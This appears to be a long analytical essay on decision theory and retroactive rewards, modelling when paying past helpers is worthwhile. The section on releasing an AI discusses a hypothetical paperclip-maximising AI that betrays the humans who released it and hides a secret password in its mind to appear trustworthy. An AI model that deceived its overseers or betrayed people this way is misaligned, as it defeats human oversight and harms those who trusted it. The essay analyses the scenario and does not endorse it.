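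*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent LessWrong post, tries to make the theory precise enough to use. It starts from the fact that the traveller in the hitchhiker problem can already see that he is in the city, which on a logical map is downstream of his decision to pay. On an ordinary causal map, he could not observe anything downstream of his decision before making it, because everything an act causes lies in the future.

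The post therefore distinguishes two ways of doing the calculation. If the traveller keeps the observation while he changes his output, he finds he is safe either way and refuses to pay. If he first forgets everything downstream of his output, he finds he is saved only if he pays. With a rescue worth 1,000 and a fare of 1, paying then gives him 999 and refusing gives him 0. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' finding that updatelessness explains why FDT leaves the extra $1,000 in the transparent box.

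The agent must also decide whether to cut the links between his output and whatever is upstream of it, as CDT does with acts. This choice makes no difference in the hitchhiker problem, but it matters in others. Leaving the links in place seems more likely to make him cooperate with distant agents who think like him, as in ECL. The post leaves the choice open.

*Operationalizing FDT* proposes drawing the map from patterns of independence, as researchers do when they infer causes from data. For example, two mathematical facts might be correlated in an agent's beliefs but become independent once she knows a third. This works only while she is uncertain about them, so an agent who already knows the facts would have to return to an earlier state of her beliefs. One possible tool is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs,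 because its earlier probabilities could serve as that earlier state.

Another proposal, which does not require ignorance, treats two facts as linked if their shortest proofs share structure, so that a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. The post extends this to arguments that fall short of proof.

This is still far from a procedure that Ben could follow. The post's method starts with an intuitive map and revises it until the patterns of independence fit. According to the post, a proper formal version would have to remove that intuitive first step. Two people with different intuitions about Ana's guess might well end up with different maps.

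### Which prior to use

Updateless theories also need a prior, the set of beliefs an agent uses to judge his policies. Under these theories, Ben should ignore some of what he has learned, but there is no agreement on how much.

In the original example, the prior hardly matters. Ben receives the benefit and pays for it in the same situation, so paying Ana is the better policy under any prior that gives him some chance of meeting a person like her. The prior matters much more when the benefit comes in one situation and the payment in another.

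Suppose that Ana's effort costs her 40 but may fail, in which case it is worth nothing to Ben. He can pay her 100 for trying or 100 only if she succeeds. She tries, fails, and can show him that she tried. Whether he should pay under UDT depends on the chance of success in his prior:

- At 50%, a payment for success is enough to make Ana try, because she expects 50. This policy is worth 0.5 × 900 = 450 to Ben, while paying for any attempt is worth 500 − 100 = 400. He should pay nothing for the failure.
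- At 20%, a payment for success is worth only 20 to Ana, so she would not try. Paying for any attempt is worth 200 − 100 = 100 to Ben, which is better than nothing. He should pay for the failure.
- At 5%, paying for any attempt is worth 50 − 100 = −50 to Ben. He should pay nothing.

Ben might have held all three estimates at different times, as he learned how often such efforts succeed. UDT does not specify which one to use. Under Gauthier's later test, he would refuse in every case, because paying for a failure would leave him worse off than if he had never had a policy of paying for attempts.

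An obvious choice is what Ben believed just before Ana decided. That keeps most of his knowledge and fits the idea of a commitment he could have made. But a rewarder that did not exist then had no beliefs to use. It could use the actor's beliefs, or those it would have had if it had existed earlier, but it would have to justify either choice.

A much earlier prior, from before the agent had observed anything, applies to every rewarder. But it creates another problem, because the rewarder must then give weight to possibilities it knows are false, such as a world in which people help only those who never pay. Only the prior can set those weights, and two reasonable agents could disagree about them.

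*Operationalizing FDT* accepts a version of this. Its agent never updates on observations, because updating could make it count the same evidence twice. It would give more weight to worlds that contain many copies of itself, and then also credit its decision with what all those copies do. The post suggests that the agent can still behave mostly normally by choosing acts that lead to good outcomes in worlds where it would make the same observations.

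But the agent must still learn from logical arguments, or it could not work out what to do. The post therefore has to let the agent change its beliefs based on its own internal reasoning but not on what an external calculator displays, a boundary the post calls "arbitrary and ugly".

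## Measuring the strength of the incentive

The last section mostly assumed that Ana could predict Ben perfectly. Real people can only partly tell who will pay them, so a rewarder who chooses between policies, as UDT recommends, has to weigh the extra help he gets by being someone who pays against what he spends on rewards. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers. Closely related models appear in the literature on Newcomb's problem and in Gauthier's work on cooperation.

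### The condition for paying

Let b be what the help is worth to the rewarder and k what the reward costs him. Let q₁ be the probability that he gets help if his policy is to pay when helped, and q₀ the probability if his policy is never to pay. A payer expects q₁(b − k), because he pays only after someone has helped him, and a non-payer expects q₀b. Paying is therefore the better policy when

q₁(b − k) > q₀b

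Dividing both sides by q₁b and rearranging gives

k/b < 1 − q₀/q₁

The left side is the share of the benefit that a payer gives away as a reward. The right side is the share of his help that he would lose by becoming a non-payer. If payers get help 40% of the time and non-payers 30%, a payer would lose a quarter of his help by switching, so he can give away up to a quarter of the benefit without ending up worse off than a non-payer.

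A rewarder who treats Ana's help as settled sets both probabilities to 1. The right side is then 0, so no reward, however small, is worth paying.

Even an updateless rewarder should refuse to pay if he was very likely to get help anyway. With a reward of 100 and a benefit of 1,000, a payer gains at most 900, so paying cannot be better if a non-payer's chance of help is above 90%.

### Three levels of tracking

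To find q₁ and q₀, we need to know how actors decide. Suppose the reward is 100 and many people could help Ben, at costs spread evenly from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks Ben will pay with probability p helps if her cost is below 100p. If everyone estimates p at 0.3, the 30% of people with costs below 30 help. The probability of help therefore equals the estimated probability of payment.

So q₁ is the estimate people make if Ben is a payer, and q₀ is the estimate they make if he is not. Tracking is the difference between the two.

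| Tracking | Estimate if Ben is a payer | Estimate if he is not | Value of paying | Value of never paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 270 | 300 |
| Slight | 0.32 | 0.30 | 288 | 300 |
| Stronger | 0.40 | 0.30 | 360 | 300 |

With no tracking, Ben's payments cost him an average of 30 and bring him nothing. With slight tracking, he gets extra help worth 20 but pays out 32. With stronger tracking, he gets extra help worth 100 and pays out 40. He breaks even when the estimate for a payer is one third.

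### Why high stakes can justify a weak effect

Now suppose Ana's help is worth 100,000 to Ben while the reward is still 100. Never paying is worth 30,000 to him, and paying with no tracking is worth 29,970. Each increase of 0.0001 in the chance of help is worth about 10, so an increase of about 0.0003 makes paying the better policy. The slight tracking that was too weak before now makes paying worth 1,968 more to him than never paying.

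The general formula for the increase he needs is

q₀k/(b − k)

As the benefit grows, each additional act of help is worth more to Ben, but the payments stay the same size, so even a very weak effect can be worth paying for.

The incentive may still have almost no effect on the people it is meant to motivate. If tracking raises the chance of help by 0.0003, 9,997 of 10,000 potential helpers do what they would have done if Ben never paid. Habryka could therefore be right that a future civilisation would have good reason to pay, even if his critic is right that the incentive for people today is practically zero.

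Such a small effect is also easily cancelled. If the prospect of payment deterred three people in 10,000, the policy would have no net benefit, and nobody could measure people's reactions precisely enough to rule this out.

High stakes make payment easier to justify only if the reward does not grow with them. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, an essay on LDT and AI, describes people deciding whether to release an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. They hope that it will give them half the universe in return. Since the reward is half the benefit, the condition implies that a policy of paying is worthwhile only if it makes the AI more than twice as likely to be released. But the people cannot tell whether the AI has such a policy. They guess that the chance of payment is 50% and release the AI whether or not it would pay, so it does better by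 keeping everything.

If the reward were a thousandth of the universe, a payer's chance of release would need to be only about 0.1% higher than a non-payer's for paying to be worthwhile, such as 50.05% against 50%. If the chances were equal, the AI would do better by refusing, however large the universe was.

### Whose choices the reward changes

In the case with stronger tracking, suppose there are 1,000 potential helpers. The 300 with costs below 30 help whether or not Ben is a payer, the 600 with costs above 40 never help, and the 100 in between help only if he is a payer. Being a payer therefore gets him 100 more acts of help, worth 100,000 in total, but he has to pay 400 people 100 each. He spends 40,000, or 400 per additional act, because 30,000 of it goes to people who would have helped him anyway.

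With slight tracking, he pays 320 people to get 20 more acts, so each additional act costs him 1,600 but is worth only 1,000.

The increase in the probability of help is roughly

(change in the estimate) × (size of the reward) × (share of actors per unit of cost near the threshold)

In the stronger case, this is 0.10 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.10. The last factor matters because tracking has no effect on people who are far from changing their minds. Suppose everyone's cost is 40, like Ana's. If the estimate is 0.42 for a payer and 0.38 for a non-payer, everyone helps only the payer, so paying is worth 900 and refusing is worth nothing. If the estimates are 0.95 and 0.45, tracking is far stronger, but it is useless to Ben because everyone helps both and the non-payer finishes 100 ahead.

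Payment is harder to justify when some people would help without any reward. If half of the potential helpers would help anyway, and the rest respond as they did in the case with stronger tracking, the chance of help is 0.70 for a payer and 0.65 for a non-payer. Paying is then worth 630 and refusing 650, so Ben should refuse. Results from the trust game suggest that such people are common, since many senders pass money without expecting to profit.

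Ben might try to save money by paying only the people who needed an incentive. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed a similar program for the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two copies of a program played earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Danielson's program cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. It exploits players who cooperate unconditionally, so it scores better against them than a version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser does.

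Ben could copy this only if he knew who would have helped for nothing and if other people didn't mind how he treated those people. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* makes a similar point about an LDT agent playing against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The agent defects if the rock is the only opponent it could ever face, but it cooperates with the rock if most of its likely opponents would cooperate only with an agent that does so.

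Suppose 10% of people help Ben whatever he does, and 90% help only if he pays everyone who helps. Paying everyone is worth 900 to him and paying nobody is worth 100. If he refuses payment only to the unconditional helpers, the other 90% don't help, and he again gets 100. So the cost of getting help from everyone else includes paying people who would have helped anyway.

A larger reward does not always leave the rewarder better off. In the example with evenly distributed costs and estimates of 0.40 for a payer and 0.30 for a non-payer, if everybody expects payers to give 200 instead of 100, a payer gets 200 more acts of help per 1,000 people than a non-payer, instead of 100 more. But his total payments rise from 40,000 to 160,000, because he pays twice as many people twice as much. His average advantage over a non-payer therefore falls from 60 to 40. The advantage is greatest, at 62.5, when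 the reward is 125, and it disappears when the reward reaches 250.

### The 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem

The philosopher David Lewis worked out how reliable a predictor has to be for Newcomb's problem to divide the theories. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, used two probabilities. Let A be the chooser's probability that the forecast is right if she takes the extra $1,000, and B her probability that it is right if she leaves it. In expected value, as EDT calculates it, leaving it is worth

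B × $1,000,000

and taking it is worth

(1 − A) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Leaving it is therefore better if A + B is above 1.001, or equivalently if the average of A and B is above 50.05%. Lewis's general formula for the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller sum divided by the value of the larger. If a chooser values extra money less as she gets richer, r may be above 0.001. If $1,000 were worth a fiftieth as much to her as the million, the threshold would be 51%.

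Lewis averaged the two probabilities instead of using the predictor's overall record, which can be high even when the forecast does not depend on the choice. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes, and the predictor always forecasts that they will. It is right 99% of the time, but A is 1 and B is 0, so the average is only 50%. The chooser should take both boxes under any of the theories, because the forecast is the same whatever she does.

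Leaving the $1,000 raises the probability that the opaque box is full by A + B − 1, which has to be more than 0.001. This corresponds to q₁ − q₀ in Ben's case. When Ana's help is worth 100,000 to Ben, his reward of 100 is also a thousandth of the benefit, but a difference of about 0.0003 is enough for him, because someone who takes one box gives up the $1,000 even if the box is empty, while Ben pays only if he gets help, which happens about 30% of the time.

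We can put Ben's cases on Lewis's scale by treating Ana's help as a forecast that he will pay. The average reliability is 50% with no tracking, 51% with slight tracking and 55% with stronger tracking. Ben needs about 51.7% when the benefit is 1,000 and about 50.015% when it is 100,000. These figures would change if non-payers got help more or less often than 30% of the time, so no single level of accuracy justifies retroactive rewards.

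Lewis noted that below the threshold, taking the $1,000 is rational on any conception of rationality. Similarly, a follower of UDT should refuse to pay in the first two of Ben's cases, as a causal reasoner would, so the choice of theory matters only in the third.

The threshold does not show which theory is right when the predictor's reliability exceeds it. Lewis would take the $1,000 however reliable the predictor was. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* gives the same 50.05% figure for a follower of LDT, but adds that the predictor's action must depend at least slightly on what the agent will do. If someone has filled both boxes regardless, a follower of LDT takes both.

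Lewis mainly wanted to show that the prisoner's dilemma is really two Newcomb problems side by side. His two prisoners face the same choice as the two copies of a program described earlier, between keeping $1,000 and sending the other $1,000,000, but unlike the copies, they need not think alike. Each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Most people are poor replicas of each other, but the threshold is so low that even a poor replica may be accurate enough to meet it.

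He also argued that the million only has to depend on some process that could have supported a prediction, even if nobody makes one. So if Ana helps because of a hunch, and her hunches about people are slightly better than chance, her help still tracks Ben's policy, even if she has no theory of how he thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly hold that a predictor's imperfect model is still linked to the agent's choice, though more weakly.

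### How well people must recognise each other

Gauthier needed a similar condition for constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. He first assumed that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out this argument. Let c be the value of mutual cooperation, d the lower value of mutual non-cooperation and p the probability that the other person is a constrained maximiser. A constrained maximiser expects

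pc + (1 − p)d

while a straightforward maximiser, with whom nobody will cooperate, gets d. Constrained maximisation is therefore better whenever p is above 0, however rare constrained maximisers are.

Nobody is this easy to read, but people often predict one another successfully, so they are at least "translucent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says in discussing Gauthier. It adds that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use translucency to explain why people in experiments cooperate even when each would earn more by refusing, whatever the others did.

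Once people can misread each other, constrained maximisers have to recognise their own kind often enough to make up for the times when others fool them. Let m be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and e the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. With the payoffs from the earlier game between self-modifying programs (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects), a constrained maximiser expects

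1 + pm − (1 − p)e

and a straightforward maximiser expects

1 + 2pe

Constrained maximisation is better when

m/e > 1 + 1/p

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must succeed in cooperating with each other more than three times as often as a cheat succeeds in exploiting them. If only a tenth are, the ratio must be above 11.

Ben's condition is much easier to meet. Written the same way, it is

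q₁/q₀ > b/(b − k)

When the benefit is 1,000 and the reward 100, a payer needs to get help only about 1.11 times as often as a non-payer. The ratio is this low for two reasons. First, refusing to pay improves Ben's result only from 900 to 1,000, while a successful cheat in the program game gains 2 over mutual defection, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation. Second, Ben can see whether Ana helped before he pays, so she can't exploit him, and she bears all the risk of exploitation herself. Without that risk, the condition for constrained maximisers has the same form as Ben's, because each depends only on what a cheat gains compared with what a cooperator gains.

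Moving second also avoids a possible deadlock. If each of two constrained maximisers will cooperate only if she expects the other to, both may wait forever. Mintoff discusses a solution from the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which each instead asks whether the other is someone who would return a favour done first. Ana has to recognise that Ben is this kind of person.

Treating other people's dispositions as fixed is harder to justify. Mintoff describes the objection that Gauthier's agents consider how others will respond when they decide whether to cooperate, but ignore this when they choose their own dispositions. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, but still found it defective for this kind of choice. The argument may work only for one rational person who joins a population that simply follows rules.

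The 0.30 estimate in Ben's cases raises the same problem, because people must have some reason to think a non-payer might pay them. The simplest reason is that some rewarders do pay. If a third of rewarders pay, estimates of 0.40 for payers and 0.30 for non-payers average out to the true rate. But payers do better, so other rewarders may start paying, and if they do, all the estimates will rise.

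If the estimates stay right on average and the gap between payers and non-payers stays at 0.10, paying remains the better policy until everyone does it. With a gap of 0.02, paying is better only while fewer than about 18% of rewarders pay. A small gap makes a payer much more likely than a non-payer to get help when payers are rare, because most people then expect nothing from anyone. As payers become common, non-payers get nearly as much help and keep the money. If rewarders keep switching to whichever policy is doing better, a gap of 0.02 can therefore sustain some payment, but only about 18% of potential helpers will act.

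The calculation changes if Ben's choice is linked to other rewarders' choices. Suppose Ana knows nothing about Ben but correctly estimates the share of rewarders who pay. If 10% of rewarders reason exactly as he does, and another 30% pay regardless of what he decides, her estimate is 0.40 if his reasoning leads to paying and 0.30 if it does not. Under FDT and updateless EDT, he should count the whole 0.10 difference and pay. Under updateless CDT, he counts only the effect of his own policy, which is almost nothing among many rewarders, so he should refuse.

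## When the incentive is weak or absent

Ana could meet Ben, or at least ask other people about him. Suppose instead that the rewarder is a civilisation several centuries from now, which Ana can help bring into existence by acting today. She can't visit it, read its laws or talk to anyone who has dealt with it. To track its policy, she would need to make a different estimate if the civilisation were going to refuse all such rewards.

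Most people's estimate of whether a future civilisation will reward them probably does not depend on whether it actually will. They base any estimate on history, human nature and how hopeful they feel, which would be the same in either case. Many people make no estimate at all. One participant in the retirement thread assumed that nothing they do now will have predictable effects after a break as large as artificial general intelligence, and so planned only for futures in which ordinary savings still matter. The prospect of a reward could not have motivated this person, so a civilisation would have lost nothing by withholding it.

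People's expectations track the rewarder's character more closely if the rewarder might be someone already alive. Habryka has said publicly that he intends to pay, and people who know him can judge whether he means it. If he were a different sort of person, some of them would probably expect less from him. But knowing him tells them little about strangers who will live centuries later, and his public statement is already close to a promise.

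### Releasing an AI on a guess

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the main paper on FDT, argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that followers of LDT are not especially friendly to people who do them favours. He starts with Omicron, a being who offers such an agent the two boxes from Newcomb's problem but has made no prediction. The agent takes both boxes, because it would leave the $1,000 behind only if getting the million depended on that choice.

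He applies the same reasoning to people who release a paperclip-making AI because they think there is a 50% chance it will reward them. They understand some of its code, and that part looks like logical decision theory (LDT). Later, the AI considers whether they would still have released it if it had been going to betray them. They would have, because a treacherous AI would have looked the same to them, so the AI keeps everything for itself.

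Ana could be right to act on a guess like this and help, if the guess was accurate, but her guess would give the rewarder no reason to pay.

An AI that intended to reward people would want them to be able to see that intention. Soares points out that an AI that intended to betray them would have an even stronger motive to look trustworthy. It could hide a password in a few obscure parts of its mind, which people would dismiss as ordinary complexity, and cooperate only with beings clever enough to find it.

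In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, host Daniel Filan recalls a simpler version of this problem from a tournament in which programs could read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Many of them cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a line of text declaring that it would cooperate, so a program could exploit them by including the line and defecting anyway. Filan thinks this kind of check doesn't quite make sense on reflection, but that it can be better than nothing when a program has little computing power.

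Several readers of Soares's essay thought he had ruled out large rewards but not tiny ones. One commenter considered it somewhat likely that an unaligned AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. Soares had considered a reward of a single star system. He thought the AI might need to put the chance that the humans had tracked it as low as the chance of 75 coin tosses all landing heads, about 1 in 4 × 10²², for refusing to be the better policy. He guessed that a superintelligence could become this confident by seeing that the humans had looked in the wrong place.

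Nobody can test that guess today, but it complicates Habryka's view that people needn't worry much about leaving a record of their good works. A future civilisation that is very good at working out who helped should also be good at working out who would have helped without a reward.

In *Logical Decision Theories*, Noosphere89 (2022) replied to Soares that people could supply the missing dependence by learning to read what an AI knows and intends, then releasing it only if it would keep its side of the bargain. Noosphere89 also thought there was only a 2–3% chance that the first human-level AI would improve itself so quickly that people could no longer understand it. Soares had already argued in his essay that anyone able to confirm that an AI will keep a complicated bargain could probably build one that helps people without a bargain. Either way, the proposal requires a mind to read, and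 Ana cannot inspect a civilisation that does not exist yet.

Noosphere89 added that an infinite universe contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many unaligned AIs, and inferred that a trade between them would give each side half. Interstice asked how one could divide an infinity among all the possible kinds of AI and human civilisation, and suggested that some might carry more weight than others. Equal numbers would also not make anyone's decision depend on anyone else's.

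### Whether grateful descendants are different

Soares's AI wants only paperclips, so it rewards people only if doing so gets it more paperclips. Human descendants, however, may care about Ana herself. Soares imagines a similar case, in which friendly aliens buy stored copies of human minds from the AI and give them somewhere to live. He attributes this to the aliens' compassion, not to anybody's decision theory. Ana can similarly hope for gratitude, and if she judges its likelihood well, she has an ordinary reason to help.

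Descendants who don't exist also can't deceive her with hidden passwords or false displays of good faith, so her estimate may be more accurate than the one that led people to release the AI. But an accurate estimate doesn't necessarily track whether a particular civilisation would give the reward. If she says 30% because roughly 30% of possible civilisations would, she may be perfectly calibrated and still say 30% about the ones that refuse.

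The descendants will probably have inherited some of their character from people like Ana. If she bases her estimate on how grateful people are now, and the descendants' gratitude comes from the same evolved feelings, then her estimate and their choice share a cause. Updateless EDT can count this as a reason to give the reward, unless the descendants already know how grateful they are. The shared cause matters much less under FDT, because Ana has looked at human feelings in general and hasn't predicted the outcome of the descendants' reasoning.

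People also have strong reasons besides a reward to prevent a catastrophe. Someone may work to make AI safe because she wants to save her children or enjoys the problem, so a civilisation's only reason to reward her may be gratitude.

So most of Soares's argument applies to descendants too. He shows that the lack of tracking removes one reason for paying. A paperclip-making AI has no other reason to pay, but descendants may.

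### FairBot and PrudentBot

Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, was more optimistic in a LessWrong exchange about whether money will matter after artificial general intelligence. Leake thought money would be useless then, and that people should spend it now on making the transition go well. Leake also thought that helping to slow AI progress would be the best way to get a share of what the eventual winners distribute. If the winners follow LDT, Leake argued, they will reliably repay those who helped them, because being the kind of agent that does so makes them more likely to succeed.

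A critic replied that LDT doesn't work this way. Its followers, like the program PrudentBot and unlike FairBot, reward cooperation only if it was conditional on their own. To make her help conditional on a future AI's cooperation, a person today would have to analyse the AI's code far better than anyone can.

Both programs come from a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two programs read each other's code and then choose whether to cooperate. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

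Two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem implies that a formal system can prove a statement if it can prove that the statement is true whenever it is provable. Let S be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If S is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this if-then statement, so it can also prove S. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

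PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It uses a slightly stronger formal system for the second proof, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if the original system is consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

| Opponent | What FairBot does | What PrudentBot does |
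|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |

With the payoffs used earlier, FairBot scores 2 against the program that always cooperates, while PrudentBot scores 3. PrudentBot can safely exploit this opponent because the opponent would have cooperated with any program. One LessWrong commenter thought using DefectBot as the test was a little arbitrary, since what matters is whether the opponent's move responds to one's own. The commenter proposed a variant, SharkBot, that tests for this more directly.

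Leake describes a rewarder like FairBot, which would reward Ana simply because she helped. The critic describes one like PrudentBot, which would also check that she wouldn't have helped someone who refuses to reward her. Ana fails that check if she helped on a guess that had nothing to do with this rewarder.

The critic is right that LDT does not imply reliable repayment. But the comparison with PrudentBot is slightly overstated, because an LDT agent may treat unconditional helpers well if other people's help depends on how it treats those helpers.

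Leake answered that nobody needs to be certain that a person will pay, since someone can have some confidence of it and weigh her decision accordingly. The critic accepted that some people might pay, but thought they would do so because they value reciprocity, not because they were trading acausally. Leake then asked whether people who don't value reciprocity would always be left behind in Parfit's hitchhiker, and predicted that Yudkowsky would reliably pay the driver, or repay those who had helped him, even if he did not value reciprocity at all.

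The driver, though, can read the traveller's intentions with 99% accuracy, and Ana can't do that with a distant civilisation. Yudkowsky is a better example for Leake because he has written about these theories for years, so people who help him could base their estimates on a good deal of knowledge about how he reasons. Most people who might control the future have left no such record, and many have not been born.

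Some proponents of LDT have tried to avoid relying on human judgement. They imagine two people racing to build a superintelligence, each of whom could make a disaster less likely by slowing down. Each resolves that if her AI wins, it will pursue a mixture of both people's values, giving the loser's values more weight the more likely the loser was to have done the same. The loser cannot fool the winner's AI about this, because it is far more intelligent than she is. Each therefore has a reason to slow down and to be someone who would share.

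This makes the checking more accurate, but it only covers people who might have won. The winner shares because of what her rival's AI would have done if the rival had won, so she must also judge her policy as it looked before anybody knew the result. Ana has no chance of controlling the future, so she cannot offer a share of it in return.

### Reaching the same conclusion separately

The best argument for a real incentive is that Ana may not need to know anything about a particular rewarder, because she could work out what a rational rewarder in that position would conclude. If the rewarder later works through the same question, both answers depend on the same abstract fact, like the answers of two calculators adding the same numbers. This holds even though Ana and the rewarder live centuries apart.

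Only a small minority would need to be able to do this. Suppose again that help costs people anything from 0 to 100, the reward is 100 and the benefit is 1,000. Suppose also that 5% of potential helpers work out correctly what rewarders will do, while everyone else guesses 0.3. If rewarders pay, the chance of help is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335

and if they refuse, it is

0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285

Paying is then worth 0.335 × 900 = 301.5 to the rewarder, compared with 285 for refusing. Paying breaks even when about 3.2% of helpers are careful reasoners. If the benefit were 100,000, about one in 3,300 would be enough.

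Yudkowsky once made a similar argument about games in which smart players face weaker ones who cannot tell which rounds are private. If the smart players' strategy were to defect in private rounds, the weaker players would foresee it, so the smart players would choose to cooperate in every round. A commenter on Soares's essay cited this argument as a source of the idea that people could count on cooperation from LDT agents. Yudkowsky replied that by a weaker player he had meant one that could still simulate other players faithfully, and that he had not realised the discussion was about humans. The commenter disputed this because the original discussion had mentioned humans. On either reading, the argument requires the weaker player to be able to predict the strategy correctly.

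Ana has to predict the rewarders' decision correctly and for the right reason. If she would conclude that they reward the action whether or not they really do, perhaps because she likes the idea, then her prediction doesn't depend on their decision. This is hard to rule out in oneself, since someone who already wants to do a good deed may easily persuade herself that a rational civilisation would reward it.

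The question is also circular. Rewarders have this reason to pay only if people like Ana can work out whether they will, and to work that out, Ana has to ask whether they have a reason to pay. Paying and refusing are equally consistent, as long as careful reasoners expect whichever one rewarders choose. FairBot gives some hope, because Löb's theorem resolves a similar circle in favour of cooperation, but FairBot works with exact code and formal proofs, and Ana has neither.

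Ben might also have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on tracking. Another commenter on the essay hoped that a fully developed UDT might tell agents to choose as if they didn't yet know which agent they were, but said the idea could be crazy. If Ben gave himself an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, paying would gain him 100 in one case and lose him 100 in the other. He would pay if the money was worth more to Ana than to Ben, as it might well be if Ben belonged to a very rich civilisation.

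But Ben would then have the same reason to pay people in need who had never helped him. Ana would get the money whether or not she helped, so it would give her no incentive. It would motivate her only if Ben had some reason to favour helpers, such as gratitude or the hope that people like her can predict what he will do.

### What Habryka's 70% covers

Habryka put the chance of retroactive rewards at roughly 70%, assuming humanity comes through the transition well. He based this on great confidence that much smarter people will not accept theories that rule out such incentives, and on a weaker belief that the incentives apply to people alive today.

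The chance that Ana gets paid is lower. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the transition goes well, accepts Habryka's 70%, and gives a 10% chance that the resulting scheme would reward what she did. Her probability of payment is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.035

If she loses 40 by helping, she should help when the reward would be worth more than about 1,143 to her. A civilisation that controls many galaxies could easily provide such a reward.

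It might still struggle to give her something she values that much. One person in the thread expected to be at least as well off as now in any future where a superintelligence doesn't kill everyone or do something worse. If people live very well whether or not they helped, an extra reward may add little. Another participant thought wealth would still matter even with extreme abundance, because the number of galaxies is finite and people will compete for things that confer status.

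Kwa wanted to see evidence that someone likely to have a great deal of power would actually pay. He would have felt much better if an AI company or a government had ever mentioned rewarding people at a rate of at least 10⁻⁸ of all the resources humanity could eventually reach for each "microdoom" averted. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Someone who removed a certain catastrophe would avert a million of them, so the most that anyone would have to spend is

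1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 1%

of those resources. That would be a tiny share of the benefit, but Kwa knew of no powerful body that had suggested it.

Kwa also offered Habryka a bet. He would sell Habryka shares in his future prizes if Habryka thought they would total at least about 1% of the value of Kwa's work. He suspected no sale would happen, because people concerned about AI have such good uses for money now. A price for such shares would reflect how much buyers expect civilisation to pay him, whether or not those expectations are accurate.

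Kwa's own evidence weakens his pessimism about history. He asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for past examples, and its list included the suggestion that the usual obstacles might disappear if rewards cost a future society almost nothing, whereas past governments had to take the money from other uses that mattered to living people.

The person who raised the "practically zero" objection was concerned instead that nobody can yet calculate what FDT or UDT implies for dealings between a human and a superintelligence.

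Habryka replied that he had only been arguing against pure CDT and similar theories. This makes his position easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how large the incentive is, and on that question the objection looks stronger than he allowed. Nobody in the thread explained how ordinary people's estimates could track a far-future civilisation, and Soares gives good reason to think they usually don't.

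His 70% could still be right, because weak tracking can be enough when the stakes are very high, and a rich civilisation may want to thank the people who helped it exist.

### Whether rewarders will agree on a theory

If future rewarders are likely to hold CDT or ordinary EDT, Ana's abstract reasoning about LDT will not help her. Habryka's comparison with evolution assumes that intelligence leads people towards better theories. His critic objected that being clever doesn't make someone good at philosophy. The critic argued that millions of people are cleverer than most decision theorists, yet hardly any have invented or even taken an interest in theories like UDT. Habryka answered that many clever people also believe in spirits or reject evolution, but that intelligence still makes true beliefs more likely. He added that if today's theories are mistaken, we should expect much smarter people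 to correct them.

Evolution is an imperfect comparison because biologists could settle their dispute with fossils and genes. Decision theorists disagree about what would count as winning, so more evidence might never settle theirs. Another participant pointed out that future people could accept evolution without feeling bound by it, and the same may be true of a decision theory. DiGiovanni similarly thinks it is unrealistic to treat decisions in high-stakes bargaining as the output of any single theory.

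Future AIs might help decide who gets what, so today's language models provide some early evidence. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. Although the models come from different companies, both may have learned from the same writing about decision theory, much of it by proponents of FDT.

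The same experiment showed how easily training can change such views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled a group of answers to each problem, scored each answer against the others, and reinforced those that scored above average.

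If a share x of the other answers cooperate, cooperating earns 2x − 1 and defecting earns 2x. Defecting always earns 1 point more, so the training favoured it, even though each answer scores 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. Ben faces the same conflict between the best action given the help he already has and the best policy.

In 1,000 samples, Kimi named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often after training as before. Its answers to more abstract questions also shifted toward CDT. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never said in 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational. Afterwards, it said so 18 times.

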